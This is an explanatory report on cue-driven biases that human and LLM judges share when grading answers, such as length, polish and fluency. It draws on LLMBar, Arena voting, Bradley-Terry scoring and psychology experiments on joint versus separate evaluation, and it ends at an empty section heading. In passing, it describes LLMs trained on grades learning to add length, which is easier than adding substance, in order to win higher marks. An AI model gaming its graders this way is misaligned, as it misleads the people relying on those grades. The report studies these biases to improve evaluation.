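# Cognitive heuristics shared by human and AI judges of answers

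## How answers are graded and what a shared heuristic would be

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to write answers to questions and requests. Many requests have no answer key, so someone has to read the answers and judge them. People do some of this work and LLMs do much of the rest. An LLM prompted or trained to grade answers is called an LLM judge.

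Human and LLM judges can both overrate an answer because it is long or sounds confident. A heuristic is a shortcut in which the judge relies on something easy to notice in place of something hard to check. Three ideas from psychologists' earlier work on such shortcuts in people seem relevant. Evaluability is how easily a judge can tell whether a value is good or bad without a comparison. Processing fluency is the felt ease of reading or understanding something. The third idea is that people judge options differently when they see them together than when they see them one at a time. Whether any of these ideas explains how people and LLMs grade answers depends largely on what counts as an explanation, since two judges can make the same mistake for different reasons.

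In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built LLMBar, a test set of 419 pairs of answers, to see how well LLM judges pick the right one. In one pair, the question is what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The first answer is correct and reads, in full, "There was an independence referendum." The second is a smooth paragraph that says Catalonia was in northeastern Spain on that date, then covers its language, its economy and the long debate over independence. It never mentions the referendum, so it doesn't answer the question.

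Experts agreed on the better answer in 94% of the LLMBar pairs, against 63% and 66% agreement among human graders in two earlier collections, so the Catalonia verdict is probably not a matter of taste. LLM judges did much worse on the 319 pairs that Zeng and colleagues built to mislead. Judges built on ChatGPT scored below the 50% expected from guessing, but a pair was kept in the set only if ChatGPT-based judges mostly failed to get it right. The result shows that polish can fool a judge, but it is little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

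### Who grades, and in what format

Anyone can grade answers on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types a request, reads the answers of two anonymous models side by side and votes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024. According to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, the count had passed 10 million by June 2026. According to Arena's *FAQ*, voters include enthusiasts, students, developers and researchers. Far fewer experts grade answers. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience graded answers to 30 legal tasks.

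Arena's votes determine the rankings on a widely watched leaderboard, and the company sells evaluations drawn from its users to the laboratories that build the models. Developers also use grades in training. They commonly fit a reward model, a program that predicts which answer a grader would prefer, and then adjust the LLM until its answers earn higher predicted marks. If graders prefer longer answers even when the extra length adds nothing, the LLM may well learn to write longer answers than needed. But training on grades need not make answers longer. In one small run in *Autorubric* (2026), an LLM judge checked each answer against about seven yes-or-no criteria, and the results served directly as the training reward. The average answer to the held-out requests shrank by a third, from 1,097 to 733 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while the number that met every criterion rose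 from 21 to 30 out of 81.

In pointwise grading, the judge scores a single answer. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists scales ranging from 1–3 up to 0–100. In pairwise grading, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. Some versions force a choice and some allow a tie. Arena offers four buttons, one for each answer plus "tie" and "both are bad". Chiang and colleagues chose this format because they saw no practical way to hold a crowd of strangers to one scoring standard. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) points out that pointwise scores remain important where a mark has to mean something by itself, such as in feedback to students.

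The two formats often give conflicting results. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, note that an LLM judge can give one answer a 5 and another a 4 and still fail to prefer the first when it sees both.

Human votes show a related split. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% of the total, and their share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner stayed flat. The researchers' explanation is that voters judge "both are bad" against an internal standard that rises as AI improves, whereas picking the better of two answers requires no such standard.

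The voters in that study saw both answers whichever button they pressed, so the question a judge has to answer matters separately from what is on the screen. Psychologists call it separate evaluation when people judge options one at a time and joint evaluation when they judge them side by side, whatever the response scale. Pointwise grading is normally separate and pairwise grading is always joint, but switching from one to the other changes the response scale as well as the display. An experiment that makes both changes at once cannot show which of them mattered.

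Two aids can go with either format. The first is a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, from atomic ones, which break quality into yes-or-no items. It treats a single overall verdict more as a forerunner of the rubric than as a true rubric. The second aid is a reference answer, which the judge compares with the candidate. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swaps some correct references for wrong ones. An ideal judge should then mark a candidate as correct if it matches the wrong reference.

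*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) observes that most work on the reliability of LLM judges comes from studies of pairwise preference. The familiar complaints that these judges reward length and favour their own writing come from the same kind of study. Marking an exam against a fixed rubric is a different task, and a bias found in one task does not necessarily appear in the other.

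### Cues, and when a cue is fair evidence

A cue is an easily noticed feature of an answer, usually its length, tone or formatting, that is not the quality being graded. Cue-driven bias is a change in the verdict that a cue causes while the graded quality stays the same. If judges prefer long answers, and the long answers happen to be better, there may be no bias.

A clean demonstration therefore has to keep the content fixed. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) did this for relevance, that is, whether a passage answers a search query. When the experimenters varied passages without changing their meaning, the LLM judges responded to length but rather little to sentence structure. Words copied from the query also strongly influenced their judgments. Relevance is narrower than overall quality, which makes the test cleaner, because extra words that add no meaning should not make a passage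 more relevant.

In most real answers, length and quality are harder to separate. To illustrate the problem, LMSYS, the research group that ran Arena at the time, imagined two models, one accurate but terse and the other weaker on substance but long, flowery and nicely formatted. A statistical adjustment for length can raise the first relative to the second. But LMSYS concedes in *Does style matter?* (2024) that length may go together with real quality. It gives the example of a step-by-step explanation for a reasoning problem, which makes the answer both longer and better. An adjustment that removed everything associated with length would also remove some of the quality.

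What counts as a cue also depends on the request. In another LLMBar pair, the user wants an idea for a high-school science project and asks for a plan "as detailed as you can", so the judge has to grade the answers partly on detail. The better-formatted answer proposes building a time machine, so it should still lose.

A judge who is short of time or cannot check the facts can therefore reasonably use a cue. If longer answers tend to be better, length is evidence of quality. The judge errs by giving length more weight than it deserves, or by still relying on it once the quality is clear. A cue that was reliable when people started grading can also become less reliable if developers train models on the grades, because adding length is easier than adding substance.

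### What it would mean to share a heuristic

The statement that people and LLMs share a heuristic can mean three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

In the weakest sense, human and AI judges share a heuristic if both err in the same direction, for example by rating a bad answer higher when it is more polished. Even this similarity is not guaranteed. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the wording of survey questions in ways known to shift people's answers, and the nine models they tested generally failed to shift as people do. Those models are old now, so the study is a reason not to assume a match more than a description of current systems.

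A more demanding definition requires that the same conditions strengthen or weaken the error in people and LLMs. If a clearer standard makes people rely less on length, it should do the same for an LLM judge. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the labelling of political texts. Thirteen LLMs, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers applied the same written instructions. The LLMs disagreed with one another mostly over texts that also divided the people, and clearer instructions raised agreement both among people and between people and LLMs. These findings concern disagreement, though, and judges can agree perfectly while all making the same mistake.

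In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,648 participants work through classic decision problems in a chat. A taxing conversation beforehand strengthened some of the known biases in their choices. LLMs asked to predict those choices reproduced this pattern, with the GPT-4 family doing best. Because the LLMs were predicting people's choices rather than making their own, the result bears only indirectly on how an LLM grades.

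In the strongest sense, a shared heuristic means that the same process produces the error in both judges, for instance that both mistake ease of reading for truth. Matching behaviour is not enough to show this. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found that LLMs resembled people in their overall choices on tasks that involve learning from experience, but reached those choices differently, by giving heavy weight to the most recent outcomes.

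Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested a proposed mechanism behind consumer choices. They asked 12 LLMs to choose between a standard and a premium product, with the purchase framed either as a treat or as a routine need. Every model chose the premium product more often when it was a treat, as people do. In theory, people do this because a treat makes them weigh quality more heavily relative to price. In the ten models where the researchers could measure sensitivity to price and quality, only 26% of the combinations of model and framing showed both less sensitivity to price and more to quality. The results suggest that LLMs choose by a different mechanism, but that conclusion depends on the theory being right about people, because the human side of the comparison comes from the theory and earlier consumer research.

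### Two meanings of "amplify"

Weights also help clarify a dispute over grading format. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) argues that pairwise comparison amplifies the biased preferences of LLM judges. "Amplify" can mean two things here, which a little mathematics can distinguish.

The standard tool for pairwise votes is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each competitor a strength, s, and turns the difference in strength into a chance of winning:

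P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Equal strengths give a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. Arena fits these strengths to its votes and reports them on a scale like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. In late November 2026 the top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had 1527 points and Claude Fable 5.2 had 1503, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly round-up of the rankings. That 24-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of decisive votes.

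The formula suits this job because each chatbot, like a sports team, plays many matches. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that using the formula in reward models is less straightforward. In both uses, a competitor's strength reflects only how often it wins, not why.

To get at the why, split the lead into two parts:

verdict = a × quality + b × cue + noise

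Here "quality" is the plain answer's score on the graded quality minus the other answer's, and "cue" is the same difference for the cue, which is negative if the other answer has more polish. The plain answer wins when the total is above zero. If the noise is logistic, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with a × quality + b × cue as the strength gap. The scoring model is this report's own, but it closely resembles the regression in which LMSYS added style terms to Bradley-Terry. The weight b measures the effect of the cue, and the ratio b/a is its relative weight, or how much the cue counts compared with quality.

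Suppose the plain answer leads by 1 on quality and the polished one leads by 2 on the cue. With weights of a = 1 on quality and b = 0.2 on the cue, the plain answer's net lead is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so it wins about 65% of the time. Changing the format could change the weights in two different ways.

| Weights | Relative weight b/a | Plain answer wins, given its lead on quality | Polished answer wins, if quality is equal |
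|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0.2 | 0.2 | 65% | 60% |
| a = 2, b = 0.4 | 0.2 | 77% | 69% |
| a = 1.2, b = 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% | 77% |

Doubling both weights raises the total from 0.6 to 1.2, so the better answer wins more often. It also raises the polished answer's win rate against an equally good plain one from 60% to 69%. Someone who tested only equal pairs would report that the new format amplified the bias, which is true in one sense, but would miss the judge's improvement at picking the better answer. With a = 1.2 and b = 0.6, the cue's weight has grown relative to that of quality, and the plain answer and the polished one are equally likely to win.

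Doubling both weights has the same effect on verdicts as halving the noise. A pairwise format could plausibly reduce noise, because two separate scores each add their own and a direct comparison may add less. So it would be unsurprising if the cue had a larger effect in pairwise grading, even if judges cared about polish exactly as much as before.

This crude model assumes that the effects of quality and cue add up, and its b also includes any effect polish has on how accurate the facts seem to the judge. It can still show how a test of formats might mislead. The misleading pairs in *The Comparative Trap* come from LLMBar, and in them the better answer is the less polished one. Many judges already chose the worse answer more often than not on these pairs, so increasing both weights in proportion would lower their accuracy further. For example, if the plain answer wins 45% of the time with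 a = 1 and b = 0.6, doubling both weights reduces that to 40%, even though b/a is unchanged. Only a test that varies quality and cue separately, in both formats, could distinguish this from a judge giving more relative weight to polish.

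## Experiments on people who judge options together or one at a time

Psychologists have run experiments close to this design since the early 1990s, with participants judging job candidates, second-hand books and ice cream instead of written answers. Typically, one of two options has an advantage that is hard to appreciate, and the other has an obvious one. Some participants see both options and the rest see only one. In many of these experiments, people favour one option when they see both together and the other when they see each alone.

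### The evaluability hypothesis

The best-known explanation comes from *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996), which proposed that people who judge an option alone rely mostly on the attributes they know how to evaluate. Seeing both options makes it easier to judge attributes that are hard to evaluate alone, so those attributes count for more.

In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (1999), Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues describe a traveller abroad who learns that a hotel room costs $50. The traveller knows what $50 is worth, but cannot tell whether the price is good without some idea of what rooms cost in that country. Someone who goes there every year could tell, so evaluability depends on the judge as well as on the attribute.

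How a judge rates a value depends on what the judge already knows. A judge who knows only that higher is better rates every value as about average, so a graph of judgments against values is nearly flat. A judge who knows one neutral point, such as the average, rates values above it as good and values below it as bad, with little distinction within each group, so the graph is roughly a step. If the judge knows the best and worst possible values, the graph slopes upward throughout, and more steeply when the range is narrow. A 20-point gap on an entrance test looks larger to someone who believes scores run from 550 to 650 than to someone who believes they run from 400 to 800.

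To test this, Hsee and colleagues had 294 students play the part of an admissions officer. Each student rated one foreign applicant, Jane, who had taken an invented "Academic Potential Exam". All the students read that the exam was a good measure of potential and that higher scores were better. There were 12 versions of the questionnaire, which combined four possible scores with three levels of background information. These were the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10:

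| What the student knew | Jane scored 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other scores | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average score is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst score is 1,100 and the best is 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Without background information, an extra 300 exam points raised Jane's rating by only 0.7, and no two of the four ratings differed reliably. Students who knew the average score rated her higher at 1,300 than at 1,200, but other differences in her score had little effect. Among students who knew the range, each increase in score raised her rating, and the full 300 points raised it by 5.3. No student compared two applicants, so knowing the range was enough by itself to make them sensitive to the score.

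A 1992 survey that Hsee and colleagues discuss suggests how insensitive people can be to a number when they have nothing to compare it with. Three groups said how much they would pay to save migrating birds from uncovered oil ponds. The averages were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Someone grading a single answer that lists five causes of a war may similarly have no idea whether five is a lot.

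### When the preferred option changes

One of Hsee's experiments tested the hypothesis with two options that were each better on one attribute. In it, 116 students priced second-hand music dictionaries, one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover and another with 10,000 entries that looked new. Students who saw both would pay more for the fuller dictionary, while those who saw only one tended to pay more if it was the smaller, newer-looking one. Few students know how many entries a music dictionary should have, so without a second dictionary for comparison, the number of entries is harder to judge than a torn cover.

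Another experiment asked 112 students how much they would pay a computer programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the KY language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both candidates offered $33,200 to the experienced one and $31,200 to the one with better grades. Students who saw only one candidate offered $26,800 if it was the experienced one and $32,700 if it was the one with better grades. Most of the change came from the experienced candidate, whose offer was $6,400 higher when students saw both. This fits the students' own reports that they had a clearer idea of the grades, which averaged 3.7 on a four-point scale, than of the programming experience, which averaged 2.1.

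The $2,000 lead in the joint condition and the newer-looking dictionary's lead when students saw the books separately each had a p-value of 0.1, meaning that a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in ten if there were no real difference. But the hypothesis is about the change between conditions, and in both experiments that change was far larger than chance would plausibly produce.

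Grades and programming experience differ in many ways besides evaluability, so the cause could still be something else. Hsee's experiment with CD players addressed this by changing evaluability directly. In it, 202 students priced two players, one that held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and one that held 20 discs and had 0.01% distortion. All the students learned that less distortion meant better sound. Half also learned that most players on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%.

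| Information and display | Average price for the better-sounding player | Average price for the 20-disc player |
|---|---|---|
| No range, both players shown | $228 | $204 |
| No range, one player shown | $212 | $256 |
| Range given, both players shown | $222 | $186 |
| Range given, one player shown | $222 | $177 |

Adding one sentence about the range made the reversal disappear. It changed the judgments of people who saw a single player, so that their order of preference matched that of people who saw both. This is the strongest evidence for the hypothesis, because the players and the form of the answer stayed the same throughout. It also suggests that a grader could get much of the benefit of seeing a second answer from a good description of what strong and weak answers look like.

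Hsee and colleagues also discuss a case much closer to grading. In the Dr. Fox studies, students rated slick lecturers with little to say higher than duller ones who covered the material in depth. In a 1984 review of research on student ratings, H. W. Marsh suggested that students have heard enough lecturers to recognise an expressive one, but have no such standard for how much a lecture should cover. Marsh predicted that students would judge content more accurately if they compared a lecture rich in content with a thin one. Hsee and colleagues quote this prediction as a forerunner of their own idea, but cite no experiment that tested it.

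### The display and the response scale

Bazerman, Loewenstein and White first demonstrated a joint-separate reversal in 1992, using a dispute between neighbours over money from a vacant lot. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each of them $500. When participants saw the two settlements together, 75% judged the first more acceptable. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% gave the equal split the higher rating.

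In this experiment, people who saw the pair of settlements picked one, while people who saw single settlements used a rating scale, so the form of the response changed along with the display. Hsee and colleagues call the display the evaluation mode and the form of the response the evaluation scale. In the experiments with dictionaries, programmers and CD players, everyone named a sum of money whether they saw one option or both, so a change of scale cannot explain those reversals.

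However, the scale alone can change which option people prefer. Hsee and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Nowlis and Simonson in which every participant saw several products at once. Participants who chose a microwave oven favoured a $139 Goldstar, while those who rated how likely they were to buy each one favoured a $179 Panasonic. Nowlis and Simonson thought that choosing draws attention to attributes that are easy to compare, such as price, and that rating suits attributes with richer associations, such as brand.

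Other research found that the most important attribute tends to count for more when people choose between options than when they adjust one option to match another. In a 1988 study by Tversky and colleagues, one candidate for an engineering job scored 86 on technical skill and 76 on human relations, and the other scored 78 and 91. Most people chose the first. Other participants saw the same pair with one score missing and filled in a number that would make the candidates equally attractive. Their numbers implied a preference for the second. Both groups saw two candidates, so evaluability is a poor explanation for the difference.

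For graded answers, display and scale combine in four ways:

| | Judge gives a score | Judge makes a choice |
|---|---|---|
| One answer shown | Pointwise grading | Pass or fail |
| Two answers shown | A score for each, side by side | Pairwise grading |

Pointwise and pairwise grading differ both in whether the judge sees one answer or two at a time and in whether the judge scores answers or chooses between them. A study that compares the two methods therefore also needs a condition that changes only one of these, most obviously one where the judge sees both answers and scores each. The same caution applies to studies that compare people's ratings of AI answers with their rankings.

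Separate evaluation is partly a matter of degree because, as Hsee and colleagues note, a person who sees options one after another can remember the earlier ones and compare. A teacher halfway through a pile of essays, for example, has some idea of what the class can do. An LLM judge that receives each answer in a new conversation has no memory of the others, so its pointwise grading is closer to purely separate evaluation.

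### Less is better

None of the experiments so far had an undisputed right answer. An employer might have good reasons to prefer grades to experience, and a person who turns down $600 for an equal split has not obviously made a mistake. A reversal shows that at least one format fails to capture a stable preference, but not which one.

In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) tested pairs of options in which one was clearly worth more. In one experiment, 69 students imagined buying ice cream on a beach. One vendor put 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, leaving it visibly underfilled. The other heaped 7 ounces into a 5-ounce cup. Students who saw only one serving would pay an average of $1.66 for the larger amount and $2.26 for the smaller. Students who saw both would pay an average of $1.85 for the larger amount and $1.56 for the smaller.

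Another 104 students priced dinnerware in a clearance sale. One set had 24 pieces, all intact. The other had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups and eight saucers, but nine of these extra pieces were broken, leaving 31 intact pieces. When students saw only one set, they valued the larger set at $23.25 on average and the smaller one at $32.69. When they saw both, they valued the larger set at $32.03 and the smaller one at $29.70. In a third experiment, each student judged only one gift from a friend. Students rated the friend as more generous for giving a $45 scarf than for giving a $55 coat. The scarf was among the most expensive in its shop, and the coat was among the cheapest.

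In each case, people who saw one option judged it against something readily available, such as the size of the cup. The equivalent in grading might be a short answer that does everything it sets out to do and a longer one with more correct points but also a few wrong ones. The comparison with dinnerware is inexact, because an owner can throw away a broken saucer and lose nothing, whereas a reader may act on a false statement. A grader who marks down the longer answer for its errors could therefore well be right.

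In *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated these three experiments with 403 participants after registering their plans. Their results below are effect sizes, which express differences between averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual responses vary.

| Experiment | Less is better when seen alone: original | Replication | More is better side by side: original | Replication |
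|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarf and coat | 0.70 | 0.99 | not tested | not tested |
| Ice cream | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Dinnerware | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

The surprising result, from people who judged options one at a time, held up in all three experiments, although the effect for ice cream was less than half its original size. The more obvious result, from people who judged options together, held up less well. For dinnerware, its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.23, so the replication gives no clear sign that people preferred the larger set even when they could see that it included everything in the smaller one. The effect sizes for the two results were calculated slightly differently, so they are not directly comparable.

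*Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk about this replication at the SIPS psychology conference, concluded that the proposed mechanism may be wrong. That worry is reasonable but perhaps too strong. A clear preference for the smaller set that disappears in joint evaluation is still a shift in the direction the evaluability hypothesis predicts. The result does undermine the assumption that people who can see the better option will favour it. Some of them may dislike buying broken crockery.

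### When comparison exaggerates a difference

Hsee and Zhang argued in *Distinction Bias* (2004) that comparing options can also mislead people, because a small difference may look important side by side but hardly matter once they live with their choice. They gave the example of choosing between a tedious job at $70,000 a year and an interesting one at $60,000. The difference in pay is obvious when a person compares the offers. If they take the tedious job, they then have only one salary to think about, but they have to do the tedious work every day.

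Hsee and Zhang distinguish differences of degree from differences of kind. Two salaries, or two houses of different sizes, normally differ in degree. A gain and a loss differ in kind, and so do two values on opposite sides of a standard the person already holds. Hsee and Zhang expected comparison to exaggerate mainly differences of degree, because people can recognise a difference of kind without comparing the options.

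In their first experiment, 249 students imagined that they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. One group saw four sales figures together and predicted how happy they would be with each, on a scale from 1 to 9. Their average ratings were 1.66 for no sales, 3.34 for 80 copies, 6.26 for 160 and 8.54 for 240. Other groups saw one figure each, and their averages were 7.14 for 80 copies, 7.57 for 160 and 7.86 for 240. The joint group predicted a difference of 5.2 points between selling 80 copies and selling 240, while the separate groups' ratings differed by only 0.7. The joint group did not exaggerate the difference between selling no copies and selling 80, which is a difference in kind.

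Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of Hsee and Zhang's experiments with 824 online participants. The poem-book result replicated, but the experiment in which people copied and pasted positive or negative words did not show a consistent exaggeration. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt and records the outcome as mixed. Participants in every group of the poem-book experiment only imagined being the author, so it compares two kinds of imagined happiness and gives little direct evidence about how people feel afterwards.

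Hsee and Zhang built distinction bias on the earlier theory of evaluability, and both accounts start from the claim that people respond more strongly to differences of degree when they see them side by side. They differ on whether the stronger response is an improvement. A student buying a dictionary probably benefits from noticing the number of entries, but someone choosing between two nearly identical loudspeakers gains little at home from a difference in sound that is audible only in the shop.

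In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, Sunstein (2018) concludes that neither separate nor joint evaluation is reliable in general. Separate evaluation leads people to neglect features they can't assess, and joint evaluation can lead them to give too much weight to whatever differs between the options. A seller or campaigner can exploit either weakness. Sunstein thinks the better mode depends on the purpose, and that preventing discrimination may call for a different one than pleasing consumers.

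Hsee made a related point in 1998 using the example of a novelist who has written two versions of a book and asks a critic which to publish. The critic reads both, but each reader will buy only one, so even a critic with exactly the readers' tastes could recommend the less enjoyable version. Someone who votes on a pair of chatbot answers is in the critic's position, but most users see only one answer, so separate ratings may better predict what users will enjoy. The argument is weaker for accuracy, because a user who follows wrong advice about a medicine suffers from it whether or not the answer was pleasant to read.

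### An experiment where the cue was worthless

Most of these experiments lack a cue that is unrelated to quality, the feature that matters most for cue-driven bias. *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, a 2012 working paper by Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman that *Management Science* published in 2016, comes closest. In its experiment, the cue was gender and the quality was how well a person would do on a short task.

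First, 180 students did two rounds of either arithmetic or word searches. Men and women did about equally well. Then 554 students acted as employers and earned a dollar for each correct answer their employee had given in the second round. Employers saw each candidate's gender, some filler details and first-round score, which was always 9 or 10, and knew that the average was 10. In the separate condition, the employer saw one candidate and could hire that person or take somebody at random from the pool. In the joint condition, the employer saw a man and a woman, one with a score of 9 and the other with 10, and could hire either of them or take somebody at random.

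On the arithmetic task, the results reversed between the two conditions. When employers saw only one candidate, 65% of those shown a man who had scored 9 hired him, and 44% of those shown a woman who had scored 10 hired her. When employers saw this man and woman together, 3% hired the man and 57% hired the woman. Across both tasks, about 51% of employers who saw a single below-average candidate hired that person, compared with 8% in the joint condition. Part of this drop comes from the joint condition offering three options instead of two, but random choice would have lowered the figure only to about a third.

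The cause of the change is less clear. Employers in the joint condition gave more weight to performance and less to gender. When Bohnet and colleagues analysed both shifts together, only the shift towards performance remained statistically significant. This fits the evaluability hypothesis, which holds that comparing options increases the weight people give to attributes that are hard to evaluate and has little effect on the weight they give to easy ones.

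Another result fits less well. The employers knew the average, so a score of 9 should have looked slightly bad even on its own, much as scores below 1,250 did to the students who rated Jane. Yet in the arithmetic task, employers in the separate condition did not significantly favour candidates who had scored 10 over those who had scored 9. Perhaps one fewer correct answer seemed too small a difference to matter. If so, the joint condition magnified a tiny difference, as Hsee and Zhang would expect, and the outcome was good because the higher scorer was the better candidate.

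Bohnet and colleagues favour two other explanations. One is that comparison makes people think more carefully and rely less on intuition. The other is that a second candidate provides extra evidence. For example, an employer who believes that men are better at arithmetic, and then sees a woman outscore a man, has some reason to revise the belief. This second explanation applies fairly easily to grading, because a judge can learn from another answer what a good answer might contain, though the judge can also learn something false from it.

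In a smaller experiment within the same study, Bohnet and colleagues told 110 employers how a single candidate had done in the second round, which determined the employer's pay. These employers hired candidates of the stereotypically stronger gender 46% of the time and the others 43%. Employers had apparently been using gender, wrongly, to predict performance, and mostly stopped when they knew the actual result.

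Masters-Waage, Spitzmueller and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Evaluation Reduces Racial Disparities in the Promotion and Tenure Process*, examined 1,804 real promotion and tenure cases at six universities. Roughly half were considered alongside other cases and half alone. Black and Hispanic academics received on average 9% fewer negative votes from their departments in joint evaluation, after adjustment for research output, discipline, rank and other differences. This was a natural experiment on race, not a replication of the work on gender. The researchers did not choose which cases were considered together, so unmeasured differences between the two sets of cases could account for some of the gap. The result still suggests that the laboratory finding was not specific to word searches.

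Making quality visible does not always remove a bias, however. In *Decoding Gender Bias in Interviews*, Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre (2025) studied 60,000 practice interviews on a platform for software engineers. Interviewers rated the quality of women's code 12% of a standard deviation lower than men's, and the gap remained after adjustment for an objective measure of quality. In a field experiment, giving interviewers automated measures of performance did not reduce the gap. When evaluators rated code without a live conversation, there was no gap, whether or not they knew the person's gender. The bias therefore seems to have come from something in the interview itself.

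### Predictions for graded answers

Another explanation for reversals, which Hsee calls elastic justification, is that when it is unclear what people ought to do, they give in to considerations that are hard to justify. Seeing both options can make it clearer what they ought to do. In a 1993 study by Irwin and colleagues, people overwhelmingly chose cleaner air for Denver over a video recorder when they saw both, but most would pay more for the recorder when they considered the two separately. In 1998, Bazerman and colleagues similarly distinguished what people want from what they think they should want. Hsee and colleagues accept that this distinction could explain reversals where money competes with fairness, but point out that it cannot explain why information about distortion removed the reversal for CD players.

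None of these researchers tested written answers, so predictions about grading have to be extrapolations. They differ by theory and also by cue:

| Account | Tidy or messy presentation | Length | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluability | About the same weight side by side | More weight, if the judge can't tell from one answer whether it is long | More weight |
| Distinction bias | More weight for slight differences, little change for glaring ones | More weight, even for a small gap | More weight, even for a trivial omission |
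| Justifiability | Less weight | Less weight, unless length passes for thoroughness | About the same or more |

It is risky to treat surface features as a single group, because pairwise grading may affect some more than others. A grader who sees only a 400-word answer may have little idea whether that is long for the question, even though people usually treat length as an easy cue. Seeing a 250-word answer beside it makes the difference obvious. Under the evaluability hypothesis, pairwise grading could therefore make length more influential. It should change the effect of a spelling mistake less, since graders can recognize the mistake without seeing another answer.

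In the scoring model, a is the weight on quality and b is the weight on the cue. Evaluability predicts that judging answers together raises a if quality was hard to judge from one answer. If b stays the same, b/a falls. Justifiability predicts a smaller b, which also lowers b/a, so measuring only this ratio would not distinguish the two explanations. When the cue is length, it is quite possible that both weights rise, and b/a could then rise or fall.

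The evaluability hypothesis makes two further predictions that are easier to test. First, experts who already know what a good answer looks like should change their judgments less between formats than novices do. Hsee suggested the same of people in the ice-cream trade, who can price 7 ounces of ice cream without looking at the cup. Second, describing the best and worst answers should help more in pointwise grading than in pairwise grading, as giving people the range did with the CD players. If a judge given that description still favours longer answers, lack of evaluability is probably not the reason.

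### Correctness is not on display

The hypothesis depends on conditions that graded answers don't always meet. Hsee and colleagues assume that judges care about the attribute, that more of it is always better (or always worse), and that judges know which. Participants in the experiments could also see the value itself, but lacked a sense of whether it was good. The questionnaire stated that the dictionary had 20,000 entries, and Bohnet's employers read each candidate's score as a number.

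Completeness comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. If one answer lists four side effects of a drug and another lists the same four and two more, a judge comparing them can spot an omission that might have gone unnoticed in the shorter answer alone. Similarly, in the Catalonia question in LLMBar, a judge can more easily see that the smooth paragraph never names an event when it appears next to the words "independence referendum". Length meets only some of the conditions. A judge can see how long an answer is, but longer is not always better, and the judge may not know when to stop rewarding length.

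Judges know that a correct answer is better than an incorrect one, but they can't see whether an answer is correct just by reading it. Suppose one answer gives a dose of 5 milligrams and the other gives 50. Seen alone, either might pass without question. A judge who sees both learns that at least one is wrong, but not which one. A judge with a reference book can then look up the dose, and a pharmacist may already know it. Anyone else still has to choose, and may well go by the more confident tone or the fuller explanation.

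A simple calculation shows how this could turn out. Let one answer be correct and plain, and the other wrong and polished. The judge spots the error with probability p and then picks the correct answer. Otherwise the judge goes by appearances and picks the polished answer with probability c. The chance of a correct verdict is

p + (1 − p)(1 − c)

With p = 0.2 and c = 0.7, the judge is right 44% of the time. If seeing the answers together prompts a check that raises p to 0.5, the figure rises to 65%. If instead the judge can't check any further and the contrast only makes the polish more noticeable, raising c to 0.8, the figure falls to 36%. When both change, p has to reach 0.3 just to offset the rise in c. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that the benefit of side-by-side grading depends heavily on whether the judge can settle a disagreement once the comparison has exposed it.

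## Experiments on ease of reading and the marking of essays

Many psychologists think people treat ease of reading, or processing fluency, as information, so that an easy sentence seems truer, better or the work of a cleverer person. A judge who can't tell whether the right dose is 5 milligrams or 50 still notices which answer is easier to read. Processing fluency could explain a good deal about grading, because polish, familiar wording and tidy formatting can all increase it.

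### From a feeling to a verdict

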